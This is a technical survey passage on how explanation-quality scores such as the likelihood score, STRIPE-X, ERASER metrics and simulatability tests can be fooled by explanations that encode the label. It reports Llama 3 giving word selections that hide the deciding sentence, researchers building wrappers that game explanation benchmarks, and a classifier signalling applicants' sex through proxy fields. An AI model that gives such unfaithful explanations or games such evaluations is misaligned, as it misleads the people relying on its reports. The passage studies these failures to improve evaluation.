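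$$\phi(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(v,w)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(y \mid x_v = w)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(E_v \mid x_v = w, y) \parallel q(E_v \mid x_v = w)\big)\big].$$

When $a = 1$, "switching" selects $a$ with probability 0.5. That probability rises to 0.643 if the label is 1 and falls to 0.167 if the label is 0. The divergences from 0.5 are 0.041 and 0.243. Weighted by the label probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, they average to 0.102, as before.

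In this form, the penalty needs a model that predicts selections as well as one that predicts labels. Puli and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Train an evaluator model to forecast the label from selected values.
2. Run the explanation rule on every training example and record what it selects.
3. Train a second model to predict that selection. It receives the example masked by some selection that the rule uses, drawn without regard to the example, along with either the label or a blank in its place.
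4. For each test explanation, draw labels from the evaluator model's forecast.
5. Compute the divergence between the second model's prediction with each drawn label and its prediction with the blank, and average the results.

Step 4 doesn't use the true labels of the test examples because their frequencies are wrong. Among examples where "switching" shows that $a = 1$, 90% have a true label of 1, but the formula requires 70%.

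Unlike the evaluator, the second model must be retrained for each explanation method. Puli and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids this. A generative model fills in the hidden inputs to fit both the selected values and a sampled label. One then runs the explanation rule on the completed inputs and checks how often it makes the same selection. This requires a good generative model and an explanation rule fast enough to run many times.

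With either approach, the weight multiplies any error in the penalty. At a weight of 20, an error of 0.01 nats becomes 0.2, which is more than the gap between "switching" and "always a" under the likelihood score. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that a large weight can ruin the score of a sound explanation whose penalty is misestimated, while a small one can fail to screen out encoding explanations. They report that a weight of 20 put the known encoding explanations below the known sound ones. Their experiments show that a suitable weight existed for these cases, but offer little guidance on choosing one when nobody knows which explanations encode.

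### Tests on simulated data and images

Puli and colleagues simulated two processes. One is the coin example with two irrelevant coins added. The other replaces every coin except the control-flow input with a normally distributed number, and the label is more likely to be 1 when the number it follows is higher. They tested one rule for each of the three kinds of encoding described earlier. The position-based rule uses the two irrelevant inputs as its signal, and the marginal rule is "switching".

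On both processes, the likelihood score put all three rules below the ceiling, as Theorem 1 requires, but put "switching" above "always a". STRIPE-X put all three rules below the floor of −0.69 and "always a" above it.

The image experiment used the task described earlier, in which a colour determines which of two animal photographs the label refers to. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and has four square patches. The optimal explanation shows the colour and the relevant animal. The fixed explanation always shows the lower animal. Puli and colleagues trained on 8,000 images and tested on 10,000. Higher is better in every column, including the one for ROAR:

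| Explanation | Encoding | ROAR | Likelihood score | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Fixed | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position-based | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Prediction-based | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Marginal | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR can't distinguish the optimal explanation from two of the encoding ones. The likelihood score ranks the optimal explanation first, but it ranks the same two encoding explanations above the fixed one. Only STRIPE-X ranks both sound explanations, the optimal and the fixed, above the rest.

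Dividing the difference between the last two columns by 20 gives the estimated penalties. The estimate for the optimal explanation is 0.002, close to the zero it should be. The estimate for the marginal rule is 0.023, which looks too low, because "switching" in the coin example has a penalty of 0.102 with a similar ceiling (−0.325, against −0.34 for the optimal explanation here). The model that predicts selections had probably learned only part of the relationship between the label and the selection.

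The low estimate makes the result sensitive to the weight. At a weight of 10, the marginal rule would score about −0.64, which is above the floor of −0.69, so the threshold test would miss it. The rule would need a weight of about 12 to fall below the floor, compared with 2.5 for "switching".

### Why REAL-X encodes when it can show only one input

Puli and colleagues also ran REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to prevent codes, limiting its selection to one input or one image patch. REAL-X made the same selection as the marginal rule for at least 80% of inputs in the simulated data and for all of the images. Its STRIPE-X score was below the floor in both experiments.

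Poor training doesn't explain this result, because for the simulated coins Puli and colleagues skipped the selector network and searched directly for the best selection for each possible input. REAL-X is designed to maximise the likelihood score, and under this limit, maximising it leads to "switching".

In 2021, Jethani and colleagues found that REAL-X showed the control-flow input in every case on their synthetic data. The two findings are compatible because the 2021 experiments had no cap. Instead, each input shown carried a penalty of 0.05 or 0.1, so REAL-X could add the control-flow input whenever doing so raised the log-likelihood by more than the penalty. Under a cap of one, it could show the control-flow input only by leaving out the input that the label follows.

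REAL-X can also leak without a cap. Oosterhuis and colleagues built a problem with ten inputs, each 0 or 1, and all 1,024 combinations equally likely. They computed the label by multiplying the inputs in five pairs, adding the products and squaring the sum. Because they knew the whole process, they could use linear programming to approximate the lowest prediction error that a leak-free method could achieve for each average number of inputs shown. REAL-X, L2X, INVASE and a method called TabNet all had lower error than this limit, and TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two inputs. Only a method that leaks can beat the limit, although Oosterhuis and colleagues define leakage more broadly than encoding.

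Ellinson and colleagues (2026) still list REAL-X among the methods that avoid information leakage, because its predictor trains separately. Separate training does stop the predictor from learning a code. But "switching" gets its high likelihood score without a predictor that has learned the code, so separate training doesn't stop a selector from arriving at "switching".

### Word selections from Llama 3

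The last experiment looked for encoding in explanations written by a language model, where nobody had designed the rule. Puli and colleagues generated 10,000 film reviews from a template. Each review has one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. The final sentence, the control-flow input, either ends the review or tells the reader to swap the adjectives. They prompted Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, to state the sentiment about the film and pick the words that explained its answer.

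When a review called the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow", Llama 3 selected only "hollow". When a final sentence reversed the adjectives, it selected only "resplendent". In more than 70% of the data, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied, much as "switching" leaves out $c$.

To compute the scores, Puli and colleagues kept the 8,136 reviews that received one of the five most common selections, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a smaller language model, as both the evaluator and the model that predicts selections. The likelihood score was −0.497, well above the floor of −0.69, and would raise no suspicion. The penalty was 0.114, so with a weight of 20 the STRIPE-X score was −2.78. Any weight above about 1.7 puts the score below the floor, so the conclusion doesn't depend on using 20.

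Llama 3 had instructions to include all the words it had looked at, which should have led it to select the last sentence. But the prompt also called for as few words as possible, which acts like a size limit and may explain some of the encoding. The result also comes from a single 2024 model, far behind today's, on reviews with an unusual structure. It is good evidence that encoding can arise without a trained selector, but it doesn't show how often this happens in current models.

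### Can one weight work for every explanation?

In Theorem 2, the weight can depend on the explanation. Strong detection is stricter because a single score, and so a single weight, must order every pair correctly. If there are finitely many possible inputs, there are finitely many rules, and some weight is large enough for all of them. If an input can take any value in a range, there may be no such weight.

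For example, suppose an unrelated random number decides which rule to follow, "always a" on 99% of tosses and "switching" on the other 1%. This mixture is encoding, but its penalty is only 0.00044 nats and its likelihood score is −0.609. The penalty would need a weight of about 190 to put the mixture below "always c", and the required weight grows without limit as the 1% shrinks toward zero. At a weight of 20, the mixture scores −0.618 and outranks "always c". That is arguably the better order, since the mixture differs so little from a sound explanation.

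A rule that encodes on every toss can also escape the penalty. Suppose the example also has 100 irrelevant coins and a 100-sided die. The rule shows the coin that "switching" would show, plus one irrelevant coin chosen by the die, and never shows the die. A reader who knows the rule can still work out $c$ every time, and the likelihood score is still −0.441. But the penalty is computed separately for each exact selection. When $a = 1$, the chance that the rule selects $a$ together with any particular irrelevant coin is only 0.005, and learning whether such a rare event happened gives little information on average. The penalty falls to about 0.0006, and the rule's STRIPE-X score at a weight of 20 is −0.453, which beats every sound rule that shows only one coin. The weight would have to be about 430 to put the rule below the floor.

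This weakness could matter for images and long texts, where nearly every input may receive its own selection. The Llama 3 experiment avoided it by keeping only five selections.

One possible remedy is to use the divergence from the previous section as the penalty. It stays at 0.116 for the rule with the die, because it compares predictions only for explanations that the rule gives. It is also zero exactly when there is no encoding, so the proof of Theorem 2 works for it too. However, estimating it requires a retrained model, which may fail to learn the code. This remedy also does not help with the mixture rule, whose divergence, too, shrinks as the encoding becomes rarer.

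### Should an uninformative explanation outrank a partly informative one?

Strong detection ranks "always c", and even an explanation that shows nothing, above "switching", although $c$ alone doesn't help anyone predict the label. "Switching" is clearly more useful to a reader who takes the selected values at face value, because that reader predicts the label better with it. It also always shows a coin that the label really follows. In the chest-pain example, a doctor learns something from the relevant scan even without the troponin result, but may not know what to do with the troponin result alone.

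One argument for strong detection is that people use explanations to learn which inputs matter. Someone who sees "switching" will conclude that $c$ doesn't matter, which is false on every toss. "Always c" is unhelpful, but its low score makes that obvious. Another argument is that when people search for the highest-scoring rule under a size limit, a score without strong detection can steer the search towards encoding, as happened with REAL-X. A score with strong detection still ranks the sound candidates by how informative they are, so people rarely have to accept an empty explanation. With a limit of one coin, STRIPE-X would choose "always a", whose log-likelihood score is 0.170 nats lower than that of "switching".

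Strong detection is hardest to justify for explanations that barely encode. It ranks the mixture rule below an explanation that shows nothing, even though 99% of the mixture rule's explanations are the same as those of "always a". With real data the penalty is never exactly zero, so a strict ordering would often depend on estimation error.

Much of the conflict comes from combining two measurements into one number. A weight of 20 treats one nat of the penalty as equal to 20 nats of the likelihood score, and nothing in the theory supports that weight. Reporting the two measurements separately avoids choosing a weight. If the best rule's penalty is clearly larger than the estimation error, it is sensible to raise the size limit next. In the coin example, raising it by one coin is enough to replace "switching" with "complete", which scores higher and has no penalty.

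## When does a misleading explanation still get a high score in practice?

The highest possible likelihood score rules out encoding only if the evaluator's probabilities are correct and the selection rule uses nothing but the input. With real data, the evaluator's probabilities are sometimes wrong, and some explanation methods use the label as well as the input. People also tune their methods to the score. Even without these problems, the data may contain a shortcut, an input that predicts the label without being the reason for it.

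### Errors in the evaluator model

Puli and colleagues construct a case in which noise gets a perfect score. Two fair coins, $x_2$ and $x_3$, determine the label, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The other inputs, $x_1$ and $x_4$, are random numbers unrelated to anything else. Suppose the evaluator has wrongly learned to give label 1 a probability of 1 when shown only $x_1$, and label 0 a probability of 1 when shown only $x_4$. A rule that shows $x_1$ when the coins differ and $x_4$ when they match then scores 0, the maximum. If the evaluator used the correct probability of 0.5, the rule would score −0.693, the same as showing nothing.

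An evaluator this bad would be easy to catch, because its log-likelihood on held-out data would be minus infinity. A milder error would be hard to detect with a held-out test on random subsets. Suppose the evaluator gives a probability of 0.6 where the correct value is 0.5. The noise explanation then scores −0.511, which is 0.182 nats too high. But only two of the sixteen subsets have wrong forecasts, and each loses 0.020 nats, so the average held-out score falls by less than 0.003. The error raises the score about as often as it lowers it in the held-out test, while the rule shows $x_1$ only when the error favours the true label.

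Puli and colleagues suggest reducing such errors with better uncertainty estimates or with training methods that make a model rely less on shortcuts. One option is calibration, which adjusts forecasts so that events given a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time. For the likelihood score, the forecasts must be calibrated on the subsets that the explanation shows.

The check should pair those selections with examples at random. If each selection stays with its own example, the evaluator will learn any code in the explanation during recalibration, and the likelihood score will become a retrained score.

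A possible real case comes from *Don't be fooled*, which tested explanations of a model that grades diabetic eye disease on five levels from photographs of the retina. With one method, FastSHAP-KL, the evaluator's log-likelihood was slightly higher for part of the image than for the whole image. This can't happen with exact probabilities, because no rule that uses only the input can score higher than the complete input does. Puli and colleagues cite the result as an example of misestimation, which they say can come from poor uncertainty estimates or reliance on shortcuts.

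The choice of test images may also have contributed. In the full dataset, 73.5% of the photographs are normal and 2% show the most advanced disease, but the test set for explanations had equal numbers of each grade. An evaluator that has correctly learned the full dataset's frequencies should forecast them when it is shown nothing. On the balanced images, this gives an average log-likelihood of −2.49, compared with −1.61 for forecasting one fifth for every grade.

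This mismatch can make part of the input score higher than the whole input, even when every probability is right for the original population. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. A rule shows positive results and hides negative ones. In the original population, it scores −0.282, below the −0.252 for always showing the result. In a test set with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the rule scores −0.781, above the −0.880 for always showing the result. The rule does better there because showing a negative result lowers the forecast for a sick patient from 0.10 to 0.03, and the balanced set has a much larger share of sick patients.

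Scoring on the same mix of cases as the training data removes this problem. AUROC would not reveal it. On complete retinal images, the evaluator's AUROC was 0.951, about the same as the original model's 0.947. *Don't be fooled* found another small excess on hospital discharge summaries. The researchers had balanced the classes in that dataset before splitting it, so errors in the evaluator are a more likely cause.

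### Explanations built to win

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) set out to get high scores. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The researchers used film reviews and a classifier that classified 92.5% of them correctly. They measured the evaluator's accuracy and AUROC on the explanations, and counted encoding as detected if either fell more than 10% below the corresponding figure for the original system.

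Their simplest method counts how often each token (a word or piece of a word) appears in positive and in negative training reviews. For a new review, it gets a label from the classifier, then shows the $k$ tokens whose frequencies most favour that label. This is prediction-based encoding. The method uses only the classifier's label, so the explanation can't show how the classifier chose it.

The other method searches for tokens that make the evaluator predict the desired label. Anyone who can query the evaluator needs only one such token per review. An assessor could keep the evaluator private, so Hsia and colleagues also trained four substitute evaluators on the same data with different random seeds and combined their choices by majority vote.

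| Tokens shown | Evaluator accuracy, token frequencies | Evaluator accuracy, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 84.0% |
| 10 | 83.7% | 80.0% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 83.0% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 91.0% |

With ten tokens, the frequency method narrowly goes undetected, although its accuracy varied by about five points across five evaluators. Hsia and colleagues say that majority voting goes undetected with 50 or more tokens. By their figures, it also goes undetected with one token, because the labels read from the code were 89.0% accurate, only five points above the evaluator's accuracy.

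Keeping the evaluator private is therefore weak protection. The attack can also work on an evaluator that makes no mistakes, because long reviews usually contain both words that suggest praise and words that suggest criticism, and a correct evaluator will respond to whichever it receives.

These explanations have some value if the goal is to explain the data, because words that appear mostly in negative reviews are evidence that a review is negative. But they are worthless as explanations of the classifier, because two classifiers that gave the same labels for entirely different reasons would get identical explanations.

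Puli and colleagues reply that the likelihood score has weak detection, so its unconstrained maximum is safe. This answers only part of the criticism, because Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and AUROC, which lack weak detection, and they kept their explanations short.

The same strategy works in the coin example when the limit is one coin. Consider a rule that predicts the label from all three coins and then shows the one coin that best supports its prediction, choosing $a$ if $a$ and $b$ are equally good. At least one of $a$ and $b$ always matches the prediction, so the rule scores −0.441, as high as "switching". But on a quarter of tosses, $a$ and $b$ match and the label follows $b$, so the rule shows $a$, which has no influence on the label.

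If the rule may show two coins, the same strategy always finds a pair that supports its prediction with probability 0.9, so it reaches the ceiling and no longer encodes. For the film reviews, the reply would work only if ten tokens could support the prediction as strongly as the whole review does. The evaluator's accuracy kept rising with more tokens, up to 100, which suggests ten are too few.

Hsia and colleagues also attacked the two ERASER scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which depend on how the classifier responds to fragments of text. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input is a complete text, only the selected words, or the text without them. The detector also identifies which label a fragment belongs to. They then built a wrapper that returns the classifier's usual output for complete texts, but gives the predicted label a probability of 1 for the selected words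 and 0 for the leftover text.

On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention-weight explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for complete texts. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME got without the wrapper. If we reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, comprehensiveness and sufficiency add up to at most 1. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the wrapper raised LIME's total from 0.16 to 1.00.

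The likelihood score is resistant to this trick. When it is used to score explanations of a classifier, the labels are the classifier's outputs on complete texts, which the wrapper does not change. Only the evaluator sees fragments, and the assessor trains the evaluator.

### Explanations that have seen the label

Many popular methods, including LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, require a choice of which class to explain. *Don't be fooled* calls these methods class-dependent. If the user asks for an explanation of the true class, the selection can contain information about the label that is not in the input.

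In the coin example, suppose that a rule sees the label before it selects two coins. On 90% of tosses, the label agrees with the coin it follows, and the rule shows that coin and $c$, like "complete". On the rest, it shows $c$ and the other coin, from which the evaluator can only forecast 0.5. The score is

$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.5 = -0.164,$$

well above the ceiling of −0.325. The rule gains this advantage by hiding evidence against the label. *Don't be fooled* uses the same idea to prove that a class-dependent explanation can beat the full input. It gives the example of a discharge note that says a patient "denies chest pain". The patient's chance of returning to hospital may be 55%, but with "denies" hidden it could look like 80%.

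One remedy is to explain the class the model predicts. The prediction depends only on the input, so the ceiling applies again. *Don't be fooled* proves that some individual explanations can still make the predicted class look too likely. In its example, $x_1$ is 1 with probability 0.8, and $x_2$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The predicted class has probability 1 if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and 0.5 otherwise. If both inputs are 1 and the explanation shows only $x_1$, the class appears to have probability 0.75 instead of 0.5.

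A rule that always shows $x_1$ would produce the same overstatement without considering any class, so this result is less serious than it seems. A method that systematically looks for support for one class is more worrying. If a model estimates a patient's risk of death at 52%, a clinician who reads only the passages such a method highlights may miss the evidence for the other outcome.

*Don't be fooled* proposes methods that consider the whole distribution of the label. SHAP-KL gives each subset of inputs the value

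$$-\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x) \parallel p(y \mid x_v)\big),$$

where both forecasts come from the evaluator, and uses Shapley values to divide the credit among the inputs. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to produce these values in a single pass. The divergence is the same one that determines how far an explanation falls short of the likelihood score's ceiling. REAL-X also belongs to this group.

The study tested ten methods on three clinical tasks, which were detecting a heart conduction disorder from electrocardiograms, grading the retinal photographs, and predicting readmission within 30 days from discharge summaries. Its main measure is the likelihood score averaged over explanation sizes from zero to the full input. When given the true label, many of the seven class-dependent methods scored higher on part of the input than on all of it, in all three tasks. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL generally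 did not, and when they did, the excess was small. Because these two methods can't leak the true label, their excess roughly indicates how much the evaluator's errors contribute. The class-dependent methods had larger excesses, which suggests that leakage was the main cause.

The results were less clear when the class-dependent methods used the predicted label instead. Of these methods, SHAP-S and FastSHAP are the closest to the two new methods, differing from them mainly in how they value a subset. The table adds a test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Higher values in the table are better.

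| Task | SHAP-KL | SHAP-S | FastSHAP-KL | FastSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | −0.073 | −0.095 | −0.075 | −0.088 |
| Retinal photographs | −1.596 | −1.623 | −1.400 | −1.851 |
| Discharge summaries | −0.618 | −0.614 | −0.634 | −0.627 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.008 | −1.461 | not tested | not tested |

The new methods do better on every dataset except the discharge summaries, where the differences are tiny and there was little to gain, because an explanation that shows nothing would score about −0.693. Avoiding class dependence doesn't guarantee a good result. REAL-X had the highest score on the electrocardiograms, at −0.068, but was among the worst on the retinal photographs and failed to train on the discharge summaries.

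Class-dependent methods are still suitable when they explain the same class for every input. For example, a chemist might ask which parts of each molecule make a model predict that it will stop bacterial growth. Because the class is fixed in advance, it carries no information about any one molecule and can't leak the label.

### Shortcuts in the data

Even when the probabilities are right and no explanation encodes, an input can predict the label for the wrong reason. Researchers who extract passages from text usually use the maximum mutual information criterion, which selects the short passage with the most mutual information with the label. For a fixed selection, this criterion gives the same ranking as the likelihood score, so both can reward the same shortcuts.

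*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the weakness with a beer review that rates the smell highly. The sentence about smell is the right explanation. But beers that smell good often taste good too, and the reviewer's overall verdict depends partly on the smell, so sentences about taste and overall quality also predict the smell rating.

They reduce this to three binary inputs. The smell sentence $x_1$ influences the rating $y$, which equals $x_1$ with probability 0.9. The rating influences the overall verdict $x_2$, which equals $y$ with probability 0.9. The taste sentence $x_3$ matches $x_1$ and $x_2$ when they agree and is a coin toss when they don't. Each input alone predicts the rating with 90% accuracy and has a likelihood score of −0.325. If the explanation may show only one input, the score does not favor the smell sentence over the other two.

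To break the tie, Chang and colleagues use data from several environments, such as different brands of beer. Suppose that in a second environment the smell sentence is positive 60% of the time instead of 50%. The smell sentence still predicts the rating with probability 0.9, whether it is positive or negative. But the probability of a good rating when the overall verdict is positive rises to 0.926, and the probability of a poor rating when the verdict is negative falls to 0.867. For the taste sentence, the corresponding probabilities become 0.912 and 0.883.

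Their system, InvRat, has a generator that selects words and two predictors that predict the rating from them. Only one predictor also receives the brand as input. If the brand improves the prediction, the relationship between the selected words and the rating must vary by brand, and training penalizes the generator. Chang and colleagues prove that, in the three-input model, the smell sentence gives the lowest loss in the worst possible new environment. The approach requires environments that change the inputs without changing how the true cause affects the label, and choosing them requires enough knowledge of the data.

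Wei Liu and colleagues question the criterion itself in a series of papers. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) draws a causal graph of the beer reviews in which comments about smell cause the smell rating, and hidden common causes link them to comments about taste. In that graph, the taste comments add no information about the smell rating once the smell comments are known. The paper also points out that such correlations can cause training to get stuck in poor solutions, which is a separate problem from whether the best-scoring solution is right.

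*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) proposes a criterion that selects the words whose removal most changes the prediction from the rest of the text, because removing noise or a spurious input leaves that prediction unchanged. On six datasets, the paper reports up to 10.4% better overlap with passages marked by people than recent methods based on mutual information.

For Chang and colleagues' three inputs, removing the taste sentence doesn't change the score, because the other two inputs already determine the prediction. Removing either the smell sentence or the overall verdict lowers the score by 0.091 nats. The verdict matters because it is an effect of the rating, so it contains information that the smell sentence doesn't. A criterion based on removal can therefore filter out inputs linked to the label only through the label's causes, but it can't distinguish a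 cause from an effect. Like ROAR, it also has difficulty with duplicated inputs, because removing one copy doesn't change the score.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes how the generator's own selections can create spurious correlations even in clean datasets. These correlations are the codes that joint training produces. Random masks prevent them, but don't help with the beer reviews, where the correlation exists before any selection.

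Whether a shortcut makes a bad explanation depends on what one is explaining. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a passage chosen for its mutual information may accurately reflect the model's behaviour even when it isn't the real reason for the outcome. If a model predicts the smell rating from the overall verdict, a good explanation of that model should show the verdict. Puli and colleagues cite a study that used explanations to show that models can detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from signals unrelated to the disease, which it couldn't have done if the explanations had hidden those signals.

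In the three-input example, the likelihood score can identify which input a model uses if the labels come from that model. Suppose one model uses only the smell sentence and another uses only the overall verdict, and each gives probability 0.9 to the value in its input.

| Input shown | Score for actual ratings | Score for model using smell | Score for model using verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell sentence | −0.325 | −0.325 | −0.556 |
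| Overall verdict | −0.325 | −0.556 | −0.325 |
| Taste sentence | −0.325 | −0.459 | −0.459 |

All three inputs score the same for the actual ratings, but for each model, the input it uses scores highest. The others still score well above the −0.693 for showing nothing, because they are correlated with that input. The gap shrinks as the correlation gets stronger, and if two inputs were always identical, we could not tell from the score which one the model used.

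### Training the selector against an adversary

One response to codes is to add an opponent that exploits them. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) does this with three components. Arthur, a classifier, receives a small part of the input and answers with a class or "don't know". Merlin selects parts that lead Arthur to the correct class, and Morgana, the opponent, selects parts that lead it to the wrong one. Arthur is given no indication of which of them made the selection.

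Suppose pictures of boats and islands both contain sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin could show sea for boats and sky for islands, and Arthur could learn this code. Morgana defeats it by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin does better by showing an actual boat or island.

Two measurements on test data determine the guarantee. Completeness is at least $1 - \epsilon_c$ if Arthur gives the correct answer from Merlin's selections at least that often in each class. Soundness is at least $1 - \epsilon_s$ if Morgana makes him name the wrong class at most a share $\epsilon_s$ of the time. Together they give a lower bound on the average precision of Merlin's selections:

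$$\text{precision} \geq 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1 - \epsilon_c + \kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)}.$$

Precision is the chance that another example with the same selected values belongs to the same class. It equals the average of $q(y \mid x_v)$, so, like the likelihood score, it does not depend on why Merlin selected those values. $B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one, and $\alpha$ measures Morgana's success at finding persuasive selections relative to Merlin's.

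The last quantity, $\kappa$, accounts for a kind of dataset in which uninformative selections can pass the test. Wäldchen and colleagues describe one class with six pictures of one fruit each and one picture of six fish, and another with six pictures of one fish each and one picture of six fruits. Each fruit and each fish appears once in each class, so seeing one gives no information about the class. But if Arthur treats fruit as a sign of the first class and fish as a sign of the second, he is wrong about only two of the 14 pictures. Here $\kappa$ is 6, and the bound drops to 0.36, below the true precision of 0.5.

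With equal classes, $\alpha = 1$, and completeness and soundness both at 95%, the bound is 0.90 when $\kappa = 1$ and 0.71 when $\kappa = 6$. $\kappa$ is hard to compute for a complex dataset. Its known upper limit is the number of possible selections per example, which is enormous when a selection can be any set of pixels. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that $\kappa$ stays small and $\alpha$ stays large. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the bound computed under this assumption stayed below the measured precision, though it was loose for small selections.

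The guarantee's main advantage over the likelihood score is that it needs no evaluator model, so a method has no estimated probabilities to exploit. However, it doesn't rule out encoding. In the coin example without noise, if Merlin uses "switching" and Arthur believes whichever coin he sees, Arthur is always right with Merlin, but Morgana fools him whenever $a$ and $b$ differ, which is half the time. "Switching" has a precision of 0.75, so measuring soundness does show that the perfect accuracy is misleading. But "always a" has a precision of only 0.625, so precision ranks these two rules in the same order as the likelihood score does.

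Merlin also knows the true class when making selections, which would allow leakage if labels were noisy. The theory avoids this by assuming that the input fully determines the class, and it covers only two classes.

Wäldchen and colleagues used census records to test whether the system could hide discrimination. They trained it to accept only men for a job, let Merlin show one fact about each applicant, and penalised Merlin for showing sex. Without Morgana's influence on Arthur's training, Merlin signalled sex by showing education for men and working hours for women. When the researchers required high soundness, Merlin went back to showing sex despite the penalty. With a larger penalty, Merlin stopped showing sex, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, so the system could no longer discriminate.

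For this experiment, Wäldchen and colleagues removed marital status and family relationship from the records because both are strongly correlated with sex. When they kept these fields, Merlin could use them to convey an applicant's sex. Morgana protects against codes that the selection creates, but these fields actually predict sex, so Arthur has good reason to accept them.

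## How does the score compare with testing whether a reader can predict the model?

The evaluator model learns from thousands of examples what a set of selected values implies about the label. A person who reads an explanation hasn't had this training, so a good likelihood score doesn't guarantee that the explanation will help them understand the model. A more direct test is to ask readers to predict what the model will do and see whether the explanation makes their predictions more accurate, a property researchers call simulatability.

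In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim described two ways to test whether a reader can predict a model. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and works out how changing the input would affect it. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking people to edit the input until the output changed. Later studies mostly show people an edited input and ask for a prediction, which is easier to do at scale.

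### Testing people

Forward simulation in its original form is too easy for some methods. A LIME explanation includes a predicted probability, so the reader can simply copy the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another:

1. Participants study 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
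2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back.
3. They return to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predict the model's output for the same new inputs again.

The change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4 measures the effect of the explanations. The researchers also balanced the test inputs between those the model got right and those it got wrong, because otherwise people could do well by giving the true label and ignoring the model. In the counterfactual version, each test input is an altered copy of an original input, and the explanation is about the original.

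Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 answers. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME, the study tested Anchor, which finds a short rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction, and Decision Boundary, which shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction. The study also tested Prototype, a classifier that compares each input with typical examples and shows the closest one, and Composite, which combines the other four methods.

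The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns and the last two group the same answers in different ways.

| Method | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
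| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant (LIME's on the income data and Prototype's on the counterfactual test), and chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error are 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of five points. The study weakly supports two methods and doesn't show that the others are useless.

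Participants also rated the explanations, and their ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped on the counterfactual test. They rated Composite among the best, although it did not clearly improve their predictions.

### When the explanation gives the answer away

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, test written explanations on the same inputs that they explain, and correct for leakage afterwards. Their simulator is a small language model, T5-Base, that stands in for a human reader:

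1. Train the simulator to predict the explained model's output from the input and the explanation. Randomly leave out one of the two during training, so that it learns to predict from either alone.
2. For each test example, record whether the simulator is right when it has both, when it has only the input, and when it has only the explanation.
3. Put the example in the leaking group if the explanation alone was enough, and in the non-leaking group otherwise.
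4. Within each group, average the gain from adding the explanation to the input.
5. Take the plain average of the two results.

Write $t_i$ for the text of the explanation, and $\mathbb{1}[y_i \mid \cdot]$ for a quantity that is 1 if the simulator predicts the output $y_i$ correctly from the information given and 0 if not. With $k_i = \mathbb{1}[y_i \mid t_i]$ marking the leaking examples and $n_k$ the size of each group,

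$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\,k_i = k} \big(\mathbb{1}[y_i \mid x_i, t_i] - \mathbb{1}[y_i \mid x_i]\big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1).$$

Suppose there are 100 examples, and 80 of them leak:

| Group | Examples | Right from input and explanation | Right from input alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 76 | 56 | 0.25 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 9 | 10 | −0.05 |

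The overall gain is 19 examples in 100, or 0.19, but the adjusted score is only 0.10. It is lower because nearly all the gain came from explanations that gave the answer away, and the adjustment stops the larger group from dominating the score.

Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself. One of their examples asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The model answers "exhaustion" and explains that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. The explanation gives away the answer, but it is also a reason for it. They estimate that human-written explanations leak about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions and 97% of the time on a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another.

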